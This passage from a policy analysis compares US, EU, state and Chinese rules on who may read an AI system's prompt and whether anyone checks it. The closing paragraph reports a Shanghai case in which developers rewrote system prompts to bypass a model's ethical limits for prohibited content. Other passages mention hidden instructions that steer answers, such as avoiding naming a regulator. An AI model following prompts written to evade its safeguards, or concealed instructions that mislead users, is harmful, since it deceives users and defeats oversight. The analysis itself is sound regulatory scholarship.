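Neumann and colleagues write that some jurisdictions require AI vendors to disclose system prompts. The best-known US rule is weaker. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be truthful and bars their developers from deliberately building in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

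Under the order's official text in the Federal Register (2025), vendors may meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the "system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". Because of the "or", a vendor can comply without showing its prompt to anyone. The order also directs the budget office to avoid, where practicable, requiring model weights or other sensitive technical data.

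The budget office's director followed up on 11 December 2025 with a memo, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. When an agency asks companies to bid for a language model contract, it must request at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test results
- guides for users
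- a way for users to report bad outputs

The system prompt appears only in a second list, of information that an agency may request if it needs more assurance. That list covers prompts that tell the model how to answer users, especially when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It also covers prompts and filters that a vendor adds when it resells another company's model. The memo suggests that agencies may need this extra documentation for models that the public will use.

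So the purchasing agency may get to read the prompt, but only if it asks. Resellers may not have the prompt, and Vought acknowledges that what an agency can learn from them depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate. The memo doesn't give ordinary users access. A citizen could request a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency could withhold it as confidential commercial information.

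The memo doesn't require anyone to check that a disclosed prompt is the one in use. Writing in Lawfare, Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies only weak scrutiny to existing contracts. Agencies have to add the new terms to those contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. But agencies should make the disclosure terms a condition of payment, and they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A false disclosure would therefore be riskier for a federal contractor than for a company that only posts a prompt on its website.

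The request for prompts also concerns only bias and accuracy, so a vendor might not think to disclose an instruction like WhatsApp's note against recommending a regulator, especially if it is stored in a help page. Under the memo, agencies should consider asking for updated disclosures when vendors add features, but there is no rule for routine edits to a prompt.

National security systems are exempt, although the budget office encourages them to comply where they can. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. A May letter from the Department of Energy (2026) makes the memo's rules mandatory across the department and sets documentation standards and internal controls. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

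### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, companies must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, but they don't have to show them the system's instructions. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also give some information to businesses that build on their models. The Act's lists of what this documentation must contain don't include the system prompt.

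The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show compliance with the Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, and companies that sign it must send the AI Office a report on each of these models. The report must include the system prompt and describe the principles the model should follow, how it should rank instructions and which topics it should refuse. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

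Under the Code, then, the regulator reads the prompt, while the public gets at most a summary of the report, from which companies may remove sensitive commercial information. Since August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine companies. It could use that power to compare a submitted prompt with a running product, but the Code doesn't require it to do so routinely. Companies have to update a report when their assessment of the model's risks changes materially, and most edits to a prompt wouldn't meet that test. The report wouldn't cover the travel insurer's prompt, because the insurer only builds on somebody else's model.

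The Act's record-keeping rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Authorities can ask to see the logs. But the general logging rule doesn't require the logs to include the system prompt or its version, so a company could keep the required logs and still be unable to tell which instructions produced an answer. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, for many uses until December 2027.

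Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which should include saved memories and notes describing them. This right doesn't cover company-wide instructions such as "never mention a regulator", because they aren't about any particular person.

### State laws and a criminal case in China

*New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors Utilizing* (2025), a note from the law firm Fox Rothschild, advises AI companies to document more even if they don't sell to the government, because California, Utah, Maine and New York have passed transparency laws. None of these laws requires companies to show users the system prompt. California's law on the most advanced models requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new model, and New York passed a similar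 law in December 2025. The Utah and Maine laws cover telling consumers that they are talking to an AI.

California's law also protects some employees who report dangers, as the AI Futures Project had hoped. But the protection mainly covers reports of catastrophic risks and violations of that law. An engineer who revealed a hidden instruction that told the model to protect its owner's reputation probably wouldn't be protected.

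| Rule | Who gets to read the prompt | Must anyone verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | The purchaser, if the vendor chooses to disclose it | No |
| US budget memo, minimum list | Nobody | No |
| US budget memo, additional list | The purchaser, if it asks | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Nobody by default; the regulator can demand information | No, but the regulator can investigate |
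| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | The regulator, for the most capable models of companies that signed | No, but the regulator can investigate |
| EU AI Act, logs of high-risk systems | Nobody by default; the logs need not contain it | No |
| GDPR right of access | The user, but only personal data about them | No, but the user can complain to a regulator |
| Laws in California, New York, Utah and Maine | Nobody | No |

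A prompt can also become evidence after something goes wrong. Lin and colleagues describe a case in which a Shanghai court sent two developers of an AI companion app to prison. The court found that they had written and changed system prompts to get around the model's ethical limits and produce prohibited content for profit. Lin and colleagues conclude that legal responsibility falls on whoever controls the prompt. One criminal case is weak support for such a broad conclusion, particularly since Chinese courts aren't generally bound by one another's rulings. But the case does show that a court can hold a prompt's author responsible for the model's output, even where no law required the prompt to be public.
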